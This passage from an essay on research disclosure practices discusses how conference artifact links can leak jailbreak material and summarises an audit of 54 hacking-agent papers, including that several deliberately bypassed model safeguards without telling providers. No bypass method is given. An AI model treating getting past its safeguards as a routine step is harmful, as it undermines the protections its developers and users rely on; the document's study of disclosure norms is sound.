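The way conferences collect artifacts may have contributed to the problem. ACM CCS asks authors to put an anonymous link in the submitted paper, so that reviewers can open the files without learning who wrote them. The link doesn't necessarily restrict who can use it, and if the authors post the same version of the paper online, every reader gets the reviewers' link. Jailbreak researchers should put a password on anything sensitive and remove the password from the public version. Conferences could help by letting authors upload such files to the review system.

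### What authors do in a neighbouring field

Happe and Cito's audit of 54 hacking-agent papers gives some idea of what authors did before most of these rules applied. Half of the papers released code or offensive prompts, 43% did not mention availability, and only 7% withheld or restricted material for stated security reasons.

Nine of the papers, or 17%, described deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's provider. In three papers, researchers contacted providers about dangerous abilities they had seen, but not about a bypass. Happe and Cito suggest that researchers now see getting past a refusal as a routine step rather than a finding worth reporting.

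Many authors released code or prompts even though they knew someone could misuse them. Of the papers that released this material, 70% acknowledged the risk, compared with 44% of the rest. Across all 54 papers, 57% acknowledged possible misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against it, while 91% described precautions that protected the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated system. Happe and Cito conclude that conferences should ask what authors did to prevent harm, since authors can satisfy many current rules just by discussing it.

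These figures bear only indirectly on jailbreak papers. A hacking-agent paper may include a jailbreak only because the model refused the task, whereas in a jailbreak paper the jailbreak is the main result. Jailbreak researchers therefore have a much stronger reason to tell the developer, and many have done so, including Wei, Zou, Anil and their colleagues. The audit also covers only what the papers state, so it would count an author who reported privately but didn't mention it as not having reported.

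More papers may lack a statement about availability, because it is easy to leave out in any field. An audit of jailbreak papers could measure how many lack one, but it would have to count prompts, code and completions separately, because authors often release one and withhold another.
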